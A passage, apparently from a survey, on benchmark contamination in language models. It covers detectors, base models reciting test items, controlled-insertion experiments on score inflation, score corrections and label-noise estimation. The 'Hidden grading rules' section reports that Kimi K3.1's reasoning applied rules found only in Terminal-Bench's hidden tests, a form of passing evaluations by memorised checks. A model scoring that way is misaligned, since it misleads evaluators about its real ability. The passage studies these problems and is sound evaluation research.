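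Drops of 13 and 16 points are too large to be noise, but they have at least three possible causes. The models may have trained on the original tasks (what Qin and colleagues call benchleaking), their developers may have tuned them on similar tasks without using the test itself (benchmaxxing), or the altered tasks may just be harder. A model known to have had no contact with DeepSWE would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

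### Dates and topics as a confounder

The strong results for loss-based methods may have little to do with whether a page was in the training data. All of WikiMIA's unseen pages describe events from 2023 or later, so they contain names and phrases to which older models assign low probability because they are new. A program that searched the pages for recent dates could separate seen from unseen pages without using a language model.

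Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, ran such a check on six combinations of models and texts in which the seen and unseen passages came from different corpora. A classifier that read only the text reached an AUC of 0.95. When both groups come from the same source, however, the signal nearly vanishes. Fu and colleagues tested three common assumptions behind membership inference on models' pre-training data and got results close to guessing. They suggest that models learn the general distribution of their data more than individual texts. New methods still rely partly on the old WikiMIA benchmark. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, reports results on WikiMIA and a second benchmark.

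Shihab and colleagues controlled for the difference by splitting single corpora at random, so that the text-only classifier could do no better than chance. They then continued training small models on one half. Membership scores still detected the training, which shows that the signal can be real. But those models had just trained on the text, whereas a test question may appear only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

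Another reply is that weak signals add up over a benchmark. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for how many items an audit needs to detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. If the model has seen a tenth of the benchmark and *e* is 1, the audit needs about 620 items. If *e* is 0.1, it needs about 62,000, far more than the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. With a gap that small, a finding of "no evidence of contamination" on a benchmark of GSM8K's size would therefore mean very little. The formula also underestimates the number of items needed when samples are small, as it did in all nine of the matched settings where Shihab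 and colleagues could compare it with real trials.

The objection about dates and topics does not apply to the order test, which compares a benchmark only with shuffled copies of itself. It does apply to CoDeC's near-perfect AUC, because the seen datasets were parts of pre-training corpora, while the unseen ones were benchmarks, news and websites published after the models' cut-off dates.

### An audit of the detectors

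*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on sets the size of real benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores over many items and checks whether the suspect set looks more like training data than a reference set the model has never seen. When no such reference set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write one.

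The methods were right in 201 (60%) of 335 cases with a known answer, across 25 models. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions, although CoDeC can also return "uncertain", which the audit counts as a failure.

The three methods failed in different ways. On Pythia, an older family of open models, LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 cases right, because the researchers could give it reference texts from the same source. It did worse on OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's training data included the training questions of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, yet the method flagged all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. The reference set for each benchmark was its test questions, which Zarzecki and colleagues suspect differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. False positives are the worst kind of error for an auditor, who could then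 accuse a developer of using data it never used. On medical models the method made the opposite error and missed the training questions of one exam benchmark in every model.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got only 12 of the 32 Pythia cases right. Its generator, a small model trained on 2,000 documents, wrote such poor imitations that a classifier could tell them from real text without using membership scores. With a generator trained on nearly the full data, the method got 23 right, but no benchmark is that large.

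CoDeC flagged every Pythia dataset, seen or unseen, and so scored exactly half. It could not distinguish the seen parts from the unseen parts, which came from the same source. Zarzecki and colleagues still consider it useful for comparing many models on one dataset and spotting outliers. They ran all three methods with default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results somewhat.

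Combining methods has not clearly solved the problem. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) tested Min-K% and two memorisation tests on mathematics problems that had entered pre-training data naturally. None of the methods could reliably separate these problems from clean ones, even in combination. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines detectors for the more modest purpose of filtering a benchmark so that the share of contaminated questions among those kept stays below a chosen limit. If the detectors carry almost no signal, though, the filter can meet that limit only by discarding most of the benchmark.

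### Base models that recite the test

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues published much more direct evidence from base models, which have been through pre-training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a question, and cut off the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues instead let the model continue up to a fixed length. A base model will then write more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether these were real questions from the rest of the test set.

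They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer within a single generated item. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program did not count. They also excluded matches to the current question and the solved examples, so none of the matching text was in the prompt.

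Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved problem 66 of HumanEval and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions. It reproduced a typo in the original, "examble" for "example". After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, the same model produced 15 more items, 14 of which matched the test set completely.

The researchers ran the procedure on four base models and 20 benchmarks:

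| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA, recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU, recited | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
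| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The last row gives the benchmark score with every recited item marked wrong:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,(1-\ell_i)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered item *i* correctly and $\ell_i$ is 1 if it recited that item in the separate continuation runs. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems but recited 158 of them, so only six count and its score falls from 100 to 3.66. Its average over all benchmarks drops by 16.6 points, which takes it from first place to last.

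The reversal reflects how much of ERNIE's score rests on leaked questions more than how good the model is. The Anti-Hack score marks every recited question wrong, even if the model could have solved it anyway. Leaving the recited questions out instead, we can calculate from the published figures that ERNIE answered about 87% of the remaining GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 91% of the full set. Its average over the 20 benchmarks would be about 84, still the highest of the four models. On GPQA, however, its accuracy falls from 59% to about 50%, level with the other models, so the leak probably did raise its score there.

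This second calculation is too generous, because a model that can recite four-fifths of a test set in order has very likely trained on the rest too. In the fine-tuning experiments on MuSR, training on half of the questions raised scores on both halves equally, which is another reason not to treat unrecited questions as clean. ERNIE's true ability probably lies between the two averages, and finding out where would require new questions.

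WinoGrande slightly distorts the Anti-Hack scores. It consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. For example, "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases" has a twin with "harder" in place of "easier". A model that sees one twin in the prompt can write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the set, and Qin and colleagues don't regard these matches as evidence of a leak. But the matches still count in the averages and account for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview.

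### Hidden grading rules

Finished assistants rarely continue into the next test question, but their reasoning can reveal contamination. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that in 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1's reasoning included rules that appear only in those hidden tests. The reasoning of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still applied the original rule.

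In their own replication, Qin and colleagues found possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they began the models' reasoning with text that asked for a list of the instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 out of 66. In one task, harmonising a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the instructions give none.

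This evidence is weaker than the recitations because an automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and because some rules can be guessed. For instance, harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices. The six cases for the older model give some idea of how often guesses and judging errors occur. The edited tasks are more convincing, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should have dropped a guess once the instructions contradicted it.

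### Why strict matching rarely errs and often misses

A full match is very unlikely to happen by chance. If a model that has never seen a 100-token test item gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5, which is generous, its chance of producing the whole item is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Matching wrong answer options and typing errors are especially strong evidence of contamination, because nothing in the question determines them. A full match is weaker evidence on WinoGrande, where the prompt already supplies nearly every word of the twin sentence. Unlike a membership score, a recitation needs no reference set, so it can't be the result of a difference in dates or topics between two sets. It doesn't show that anyone leaked the test on purpose, since a crawler could have picked up a copy.

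The same strictness causes misses. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched only 6.1% of the solutions, so its Anti-Hack score there is still 78.66. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, ERNIE's average over all benchmarks would fall from 68.55 to 60.93. The length limit also matters, since the models could write only 256 tokens on MMLU, enough for a few questions at most, compared with 4,096 on GPQA. A test that appeared only once in the corpus would probably also go undetected because, as Fu and colleagues note, verbatim recall usually takes repeated exposure. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a rate of zero does not mean the training data was clean.

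Checking whether a model reproduces a test's exact wording usually misses paraphrases, because a model trained on a reworded question tends to reproduce the new wording. Loss-based scores are more sensitive to paraphrases. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies each of questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and compared its loss on these with its loss on questions it had not seen. The gap was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies and 0.70 for paraphrases. Measuring these gaps required a matching clean model and knowledge of which questions had been inserted, which an outsider auditing a closed model doesn't have.

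## What contamination does to test scores

Finding a test question in a corpus, or seeing a model recite it, does not show how much the leak raised the score. To measure that, researchers use controlled insertion, adding test questions to the training data in known doses. The dose can be measured as the number of copies or as their share of training tokens. These measures can give very different impressions, since a hundred copies may fill a fifth of a small corpus but a negligible part of a large one.

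### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study estimated makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The copies replaced web text, so every model of a given size saw the same number of tokens.

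The models wrote out their solutions, and a program checked whether each final answer was equivalent to the correct one. The researchers first had to fix the program, because a bug in a widely used testing package gave the benchmark's own solutions a score of only about 70%.

With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, they jumped almost to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores on these versions were 0.04% or less (two problems in 5,000) regardless of the number of copies, so the gain came from recall. But models this small could not do the mathematics anyway, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would also learn something general from the copies. It might, since Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning on MuSR also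 raised scores on unseen questions.

The doses were also huge. A hundred copies come to 140 million tokens, about 20% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's. The matches the K2 team found in its corpus were a tiny fraction of that.

### The fitted law and its floor

The loss on the reference solutions responded at much lower doses than the score. For each number of copies *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

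$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where *C* is the computing power spent on training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as *C* grows. *E* is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. In principle it reflects what nobody could predict, such as which of two equally good phrasings an author chose. The fitted *E* was 3.594 for the clean corpus and 0.0347 for 316 copies. With a single copy, nearly all the models already had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, under the usual assumptions, one copy can be worth more than infinite computing power spent on clean data.

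The figure of 3.594, however, is extrapolated from five model sizes that span about a hundredfold range of computing power, with one training run for each combination of size and dose. If the curve bends beyond that range, the true floor could be higher or lower. A loss of 3.594 also looks too high for a floor, because it corresponds to an average probability of about 2.7% for each correct token, and mathematical solutions are full of symbols that a competent model can predict. The safer conclusion is that one copy gave nearly all of these small models a lower loss than any of their clean counterparts reached.

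### Temperature and answer length

A model can have a low loss on a solution and still fail to recite it, because small risks of leaving the memorised text add up. If ℓ is the loss at each position, the chance of sampling all *T* tokens correctly is

$$P(T) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\Big), \qquad \ell_t \approx b + A\,t^{-\beta}$$

With a constant loss of 0.01 per token, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. The second expression describes the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found in most of their models: the loss falls along the solution towards a level *b*. If *b* is clearly above zero, the chance of a full recitation falls exponentially with length for long solutions. If *b* is close to zero and β is above 1, the losses shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of almost any length. If *b* is close to zero but β is smaller, the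 model can recite for a while but eventually fails.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens, changes these odds. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick others. Scores stayed roughly stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination. In the largest model with 316 copies, the same increase removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens.

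The researchers call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. The name is overstated, because the clean models had almost no ability that a high temperature could have damaged. Genuine reasoning also takes many correct steps, and the experiment does not show that it would survive a high temperature any better.

### Dilution and forgetting

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times as much web text without adding copies. The extra text lowered MATH loss for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice questions likewise lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases, so the contaminated models apparently learned some mathematics while losing the solutions they had memorised. A drop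 in test score after fine-tuning may therefore be a sign of earlier contamination.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, had already studied dilution with a mix of seven multiple-choice tests. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 out of the training data for comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, even four copies had a large effect:

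| Accuracy (%) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Further training on new text removed the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies of the test questions raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the ratio. By seven times the ratio, the model was as accurate on unseen questions as on those it had seen 144 times. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it forgot the questions only partly.

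Bordt and colleagues then inserted four tests, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on these tests rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. About 2 points of the gain were left on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

Weight decay may partly explain why models forget early training data. It is a routine step in training that multiplies every parameter by slightly less than one at each update. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps only about 5% of an early update is left. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot faster than this calculation predicts. They used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data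 and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough, because an early update can influence all the later ones even after its own contribution has decayed.

### Leaked translations

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, worked at a larger scale, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens. They first removed the roughly 10% of test sentences that were already in the corpus. Then they branched off from a clean training run and added 1, 10 or 100 copies of a 2023 translation test to the training data. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

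Sentences leaked with their translations raised scores by up to 30 points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Scores on the 2024 edition of the test, which had not leaked, rose by as much as 26 points less on average, so most of the gain did not come from better translation. Leaking only one side of each pair had small and inconsistent effects. For Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which were absent from the rest of the training data, even 100 copies of the leaked sentences left the larger model below 2 BLEU. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from a leak.

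### Scale, design and the type of test

The type of test probably explains why four copies added 11 points for Bordt and colleagues' model with 350 million parameters, while 10 copies did almost nothing for Schaeffer and colleagues' model with 344 million. Both models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so neither size nor dilution can explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, and a small drop in loss can be enough for that. On MATH, it has to reproduce a whole solution.

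Kocyigit and colleagues found that the effect of contamination faded but did not disappear, whereas Bordt and colleagues saw it disappear. The two results are compatible because the amount of training after contamination differed. In one example from Kocyigit and colleagues, the larger model's German–English score peaked near 70 BLEU after an early leak and was still around 40 at the end of training. That model had only about 28 tokens per parameter left to train on after the leak, or 1.4 times the Chinchilla ratio. In Bordt and colleagues' small model, the effect took five times the ratio to disappear, and it was still present at every dose after one times the ratio.

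The length of training also complicates the comparison between the two translation models. Both were trained on the same corpus, which gave the smaller one 325 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 41. The effect of contamination was on average 2.5 times as large in the larger model, as one would expect for two models sharing a corpus. This does not show that contamination gets worse when the corpus grows with the model. In the table above, the gain from four copies rises from 6 to about 16 points and then levels off.

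*The Contamination Paradox* argues that how much of a test a model memorises depends on the model's capacity and on the share of total training loss that memorising the test would remove. Adding fresh text makes the test a smaller part of the corpus, which reduces that share. This suggests that a single copy matters little in a very long training run, at least for tests that require a long answer. However, Wei and colleagues found that one copy raised scores on three short-answer or multiple-choice tests in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

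There are two reasons not to rely on forgetting. First, Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues both found that copies spread evenly through training have the most lasting effect, and developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads copies this way. Second, a model can retain the effect of contamination after its score stops showing it. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on five copies of GSM8K and MBPP and then on clean text, up to 25 billion tokens in total. By then the gain was close to zero, but supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both on clean data, brought it back. After fine-tuning, the inflation affected only the leaked tests, but after reinforcement learning it also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked. A base model whose scores show no inflation may therefore still have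 inflated scores after post-training.

### Answers that break when the question changes

An inflated score is a measurement error, and the model itself may be no worse. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in their contaminated models. But memorised answers can cause errors when a question changes slightly. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs with opposite answers, and Wei and colleagues added only one sentence of each pair to the training data. Their contaminated models then did worse on the other sentence than on entirely unseen ones. When they added questions in multiple-choice form and tested them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

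Evidence from large commercial models is weaker, because nobody has uncontaminated versions of them for comparison. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six models 100 MMLU questions in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and one that described key terms indirectly. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. GPT-4o scored almost 9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, possibly because it wrote the paraphrases. Paraphrasing may also have changed the questions' difficulty.

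The largest drops, almost 20 points, were in law and ethics, which the paper describes as heavily contaminated. The evidence linking these drops to contamination is weak. The researchers estimated each subject's contamination by searching the web for nine of its questions, and neither Professional Law nor Moral Scenarios, the two subjects with the large drops, is among the 15 most contaminated. The paper instead cites high rates in accounting and philosophy. The researchers also calculated the "estimated performance gain" of up to 5.4 points, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

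### The claimed link to hallucination

Reddy M and Karmakar also link contamination to hallucination, arguing that a model may do well on a leaked test by matching stored patterns and then invent facts when given new problems. They support this with work on why hallucination is unavoidable, examples of invented legal citations and drug interactions, and their own results for law and ethics.

None of this measures whether contamination makes a model hallucinate more. A wrong choice on a reworded multiple-choice question is an error, not an invented fact, and a clean model might invent just as many facts. The argument does support the weaker claim that an inflated score can make people trust a model with work it does badly. In that case contamination changes users' expectations without changing how often the model makes false statements. The paper calls for a direct causal study with controlled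 exposure. Such a study would train matched models with and without the leaked test and count their false statements on new questions. The closest result is Wei and colleagues' on WinoGrande, where memorising one sentence led to wrong answers on its twin, though that effect is confined to near-copies of the leaked item.

### Correcting scores at test time

If a test has leaked, evaluators can drop the affected questions, but detectors miss some of them, and scores on the shortened test can't be compared with older results. Anti-Hack scoring keeps the questions and marks the recited ones wrong. Another approach keeps the whole test and suppresses recall by interfering with the model while it answers.

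In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) do this by slightly altering the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts the words of a question, while leaving the wording unchanged. They train a small additional network to choose alterations, within a strict size limit, that bring the contaminated model's output probabilities close to those of a less contaminated reference model, usually the version from before fine-tuning. Other methods rewrite the question, adjust the output after repeated sampling, or switch off parts of the network that seem to be used for recall.

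Such corrections are hard to calibrate. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on three copies of each leaked question. The model scored 97.6% on leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while a clean model scored 28.7%. TED, an existing method based on repeated sampling, lowered the contaminated model's score only to 53.5%. On MMLU, TED lowered it from 89.2% to 22.4%, about half of the clean model's 45.1%. Chai and colleagues rate their own method as effective and less harmful to performance on clean questions than the alternatives.

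The method needs access to the model's weights, a sample of the benchmark and a suitable reference model. It also assumes that the leak happened, or at least got much worse, during fine-tuning. If the test was already in the pre-training data, the reference model's score may also be inflated, and matching it would preserve that part of the error. Fine-tuning can also teach real skills that the reference model lacks, and making the model behave more like the reference model may remove some of those skills along with the memorised answers.

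## Estimating how many labels are wrong

Wrong answer keys also distort test scores, as the law page example showed. Researchers use much the same methods to estimate the share of wrong labels in test sets and in training data. Nobody has the correct labels to compare with, so every method relies on finding labels that differ from people's judgments or models' predictions. Such differences also arise when an example is difficult, so every method sometimes mistakes a hard example for a mislabeled one.

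### Uniform, class-dependent and example-dependent noise

Let $y^*$ be the correct label of an example and $\tilde y$ the label in the dataset. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. Under class-dependent noise, the chances depend on the correct class. For instance, as Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, point out, annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. A transition matrix lists these chances. For film reviews that are either positive or negative, it might be

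$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(\tilde y = + \mid y^* = +) & P(\tilde y = + \mid y^* = -) \\ P(\tilde y = - \mid y^* = +) & P(\tilde y = - \mid y^* = -) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

Annotators here mislabel 5% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. If 60% of the reviews are really positive, the noise rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7%.

Under example-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the example *x*, so the matrix becomes $P(\tilde y \mid y^*, x)$. Annotators might misread 40% of sarcastic reviews but only 1% of plain ones. If 15% of the reviews are sarcastic, the noise rate is again about 7%, but about 88% of the errors are in the sarcastic reviews, which are also the hardest for a model to classify. Confusable noise, where the wrong label is a plausible alternative to the right one, is often example-dependent.

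### Free text, preferences and graders

A written answer has no fixed list of classes, so there is no matrix to estimate, and reviewers have to decide which part of each item is wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately checked the question, final answer and worked solution for each item in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. A faulty solution with a correct final answer doesn't affect a test score, but a developer who used it for fine-tuning would be training the model on a mistake.

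The only possible error in a preference pair is a reversal. If the two responses appear in random order, "left is better" and "right is better" are not meaningful classes, so class-dependent noise reduces to uniform noise. The remaining variation in the error rate depends mostly on how close the two responses are in quality, as in the Bradley–Terry model. An automatic grader has two meaningful classes, correct and incorrect attempts, so its transition matrix contains two different error rates, one for rejecting correct attempts, which lowers scores, and one for accepting incorrect attempts, which raises them.

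Sometimes annotators disagree because no single answer is right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, call a preference item subjective when both responses are acceptable and the choice depends on standards such as formality or length. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates this ambiguity, which is inherent in the task, from random mistakes, which better training or more attentive annotators can reduce. Deciding what counts as ambiguous takes judgement. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a re-annotation of two datasets that translate sentences into logic, acknowledges that other criteria for ambiguity would be equally defensible. A published noise rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers counted items without a single right answer.

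### Repeated annotation

The most direct method is to have several people label the same items. Their raw agreement overstates their reliability, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random with their usual frequencies. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), human annotators and a model judged whether the evidence supported each of 50 answers. Two rounds of human annotation agreed on 88% of the items, with a kappa of 0.77. The model agreed with the human labels on 74%, but its kappa was only 0.52, because chance would produce about 46% agreement.

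Estimating an error rate from agreement between annotators requires an assumption about how they make mistakes. If two annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong independently with probability *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A disagreement rate of 12% implies that each is wrong about 6.4% of the time, and a majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong about 1.2% of the time.

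Annotators' errors are not independent when an example misleads everyone in the same way. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image recognition. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. A majority vote of non-experts might well have confirmed the wrong label, and could just as easily have overturned a correct label on another photograph. The team trained its own annotators, who also made mistakes. On a set of challenging images where their labels differed from those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

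### Confident learning

Confident learning needs only one label for each example and a prediction from a classifier that has not trained on that example. Researchers usually get these predictions by splitting the data into parts, training on all but one and predicting the labels of the part left out.

Suppose a dataset contains ten film reviews, five labelled positive and five labelled negative:

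| Label in the data | Predicted probability of that label | Average | Counted as positive | Counted as negative | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The average probability in each row is the threshold for that class. A review counts as truly positive if its predicted probability of being positive is at least 0.70, and as truly negative if its predicted probability of being negative is at least 0.60. If an example meets the threshold for several classes, the method assigns it to the most probable one. The last review in the first row has a 0.90 probability of being negative, so the method flags its label as an error. It also flags the last review in the second row, which has a 0.85 probability of being positive.

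The fourth review in the second row shows why the thresholds matter. Its probability of being positive is 0.55, so a rule that picked the more likely class would flag it. Confident learning leaves it out because its probabilities reach neither threshold.

Next, the method scales each row up to the number of labels it really contains. The second row has four counted reviews but five labels, so its counts of 1 and 3 become 1.25 and 3.75. Dividing everything by ten gives the estimated joint distribution of given and correct labels:

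| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Labelled negative | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The estimated noise rate is 0.10 + 0.125, or 22.5%. Dividing each entry by its column total gives the transition matrix. For example, annotators mislabelled an estimated 24% of the positive reviews (0.125/0.525).

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-dependent and the errors in the predicted probabilities stay within certain limits. Real classifiers often exceed those limits on unusual examples. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten datasets and had crowd workers check flagged labels. On average, the workers confirmed that only 51% of the labels they checked were wrong. The false alarms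 included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside its cockpit.

### Examples that a model never learns

A wrong label often keeps a high loss throughout training, because the other examples support a different answer. Dataset cartography records the probability the model assigns to each example's label after every pass through the data. The most suspect labels are those whose probability has a low average and varies little.

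*Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) compared cartography with confident learning on three Russian datasets. On TERRa, a set of 2,337 sentence pairs, confident learning flagged 35.5% of the labels and cartography flagged 11%. On 49,123 forum posts labelled by emotion, confident learning flagged 3.75% and cartography flagged 9.3%. These figures can't all be noise rates, because the two methods flagged different shares of the same labels.

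The paper takes the 35.5% as a sign of heavy noise in TERRa, but the classifier was also weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weighs both classes equally) of only 0.64. A classifier that is wrong about a third of the time will disagree with about a third of the labels even if every label is correct.

The flags do contain some information, since removing the flagged examples gave better results than removing the same number at random in five of six comparisons. But on RuCoLA, a test of whether sentences are acceptable Russian, 82% of confident learning's flags and 94% of cartography's were in the less common "unacceptable" class. Removing these flagged examples made the classifier worse than leaving the data alone, which suggests that many of them were correctly labelled but difficult.

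### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also help human reviewers find suspicious items. To clean up fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues gave every question to several leading models and inspected each one where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. This catches both wrong keys and hard questions, which a person then separates. The resulting error count is a lower bound, because the reviewers never see a flawed question if all the models match the key.

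Other projects narrow the search further. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of understanding long documents, draws its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently but completely wrong according to the answer key. This finds errors efficiently, but the paper notes that the whole benchmark's error rate remains unknown without a random sample. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* relies on the finding that models rarely reject a correct translation into logic, and advises checking this on a small sample before using the method elsewhere.

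A model can also miss errors that are obvious to people. In ten cases from *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, the model accepted an answer with a deliberately corrupted explanation. A human annotator who had not seen the model's verdict accepted only one of the ten. The researchers picked these cases because the model had accepted them, so the sample doesn't measure how often the model misses such errors.

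### Item response theory

Land and Bikel look for wrong labels in the pattern of many models' answers. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In the version they use, the chance that model *m* matches the key on item *i* is

$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

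where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ how sharply the item separates weak from strong models. The value $c_i$ is the chance for very weak models, and $d_i$ is the chance for arbitrarily strong ones.

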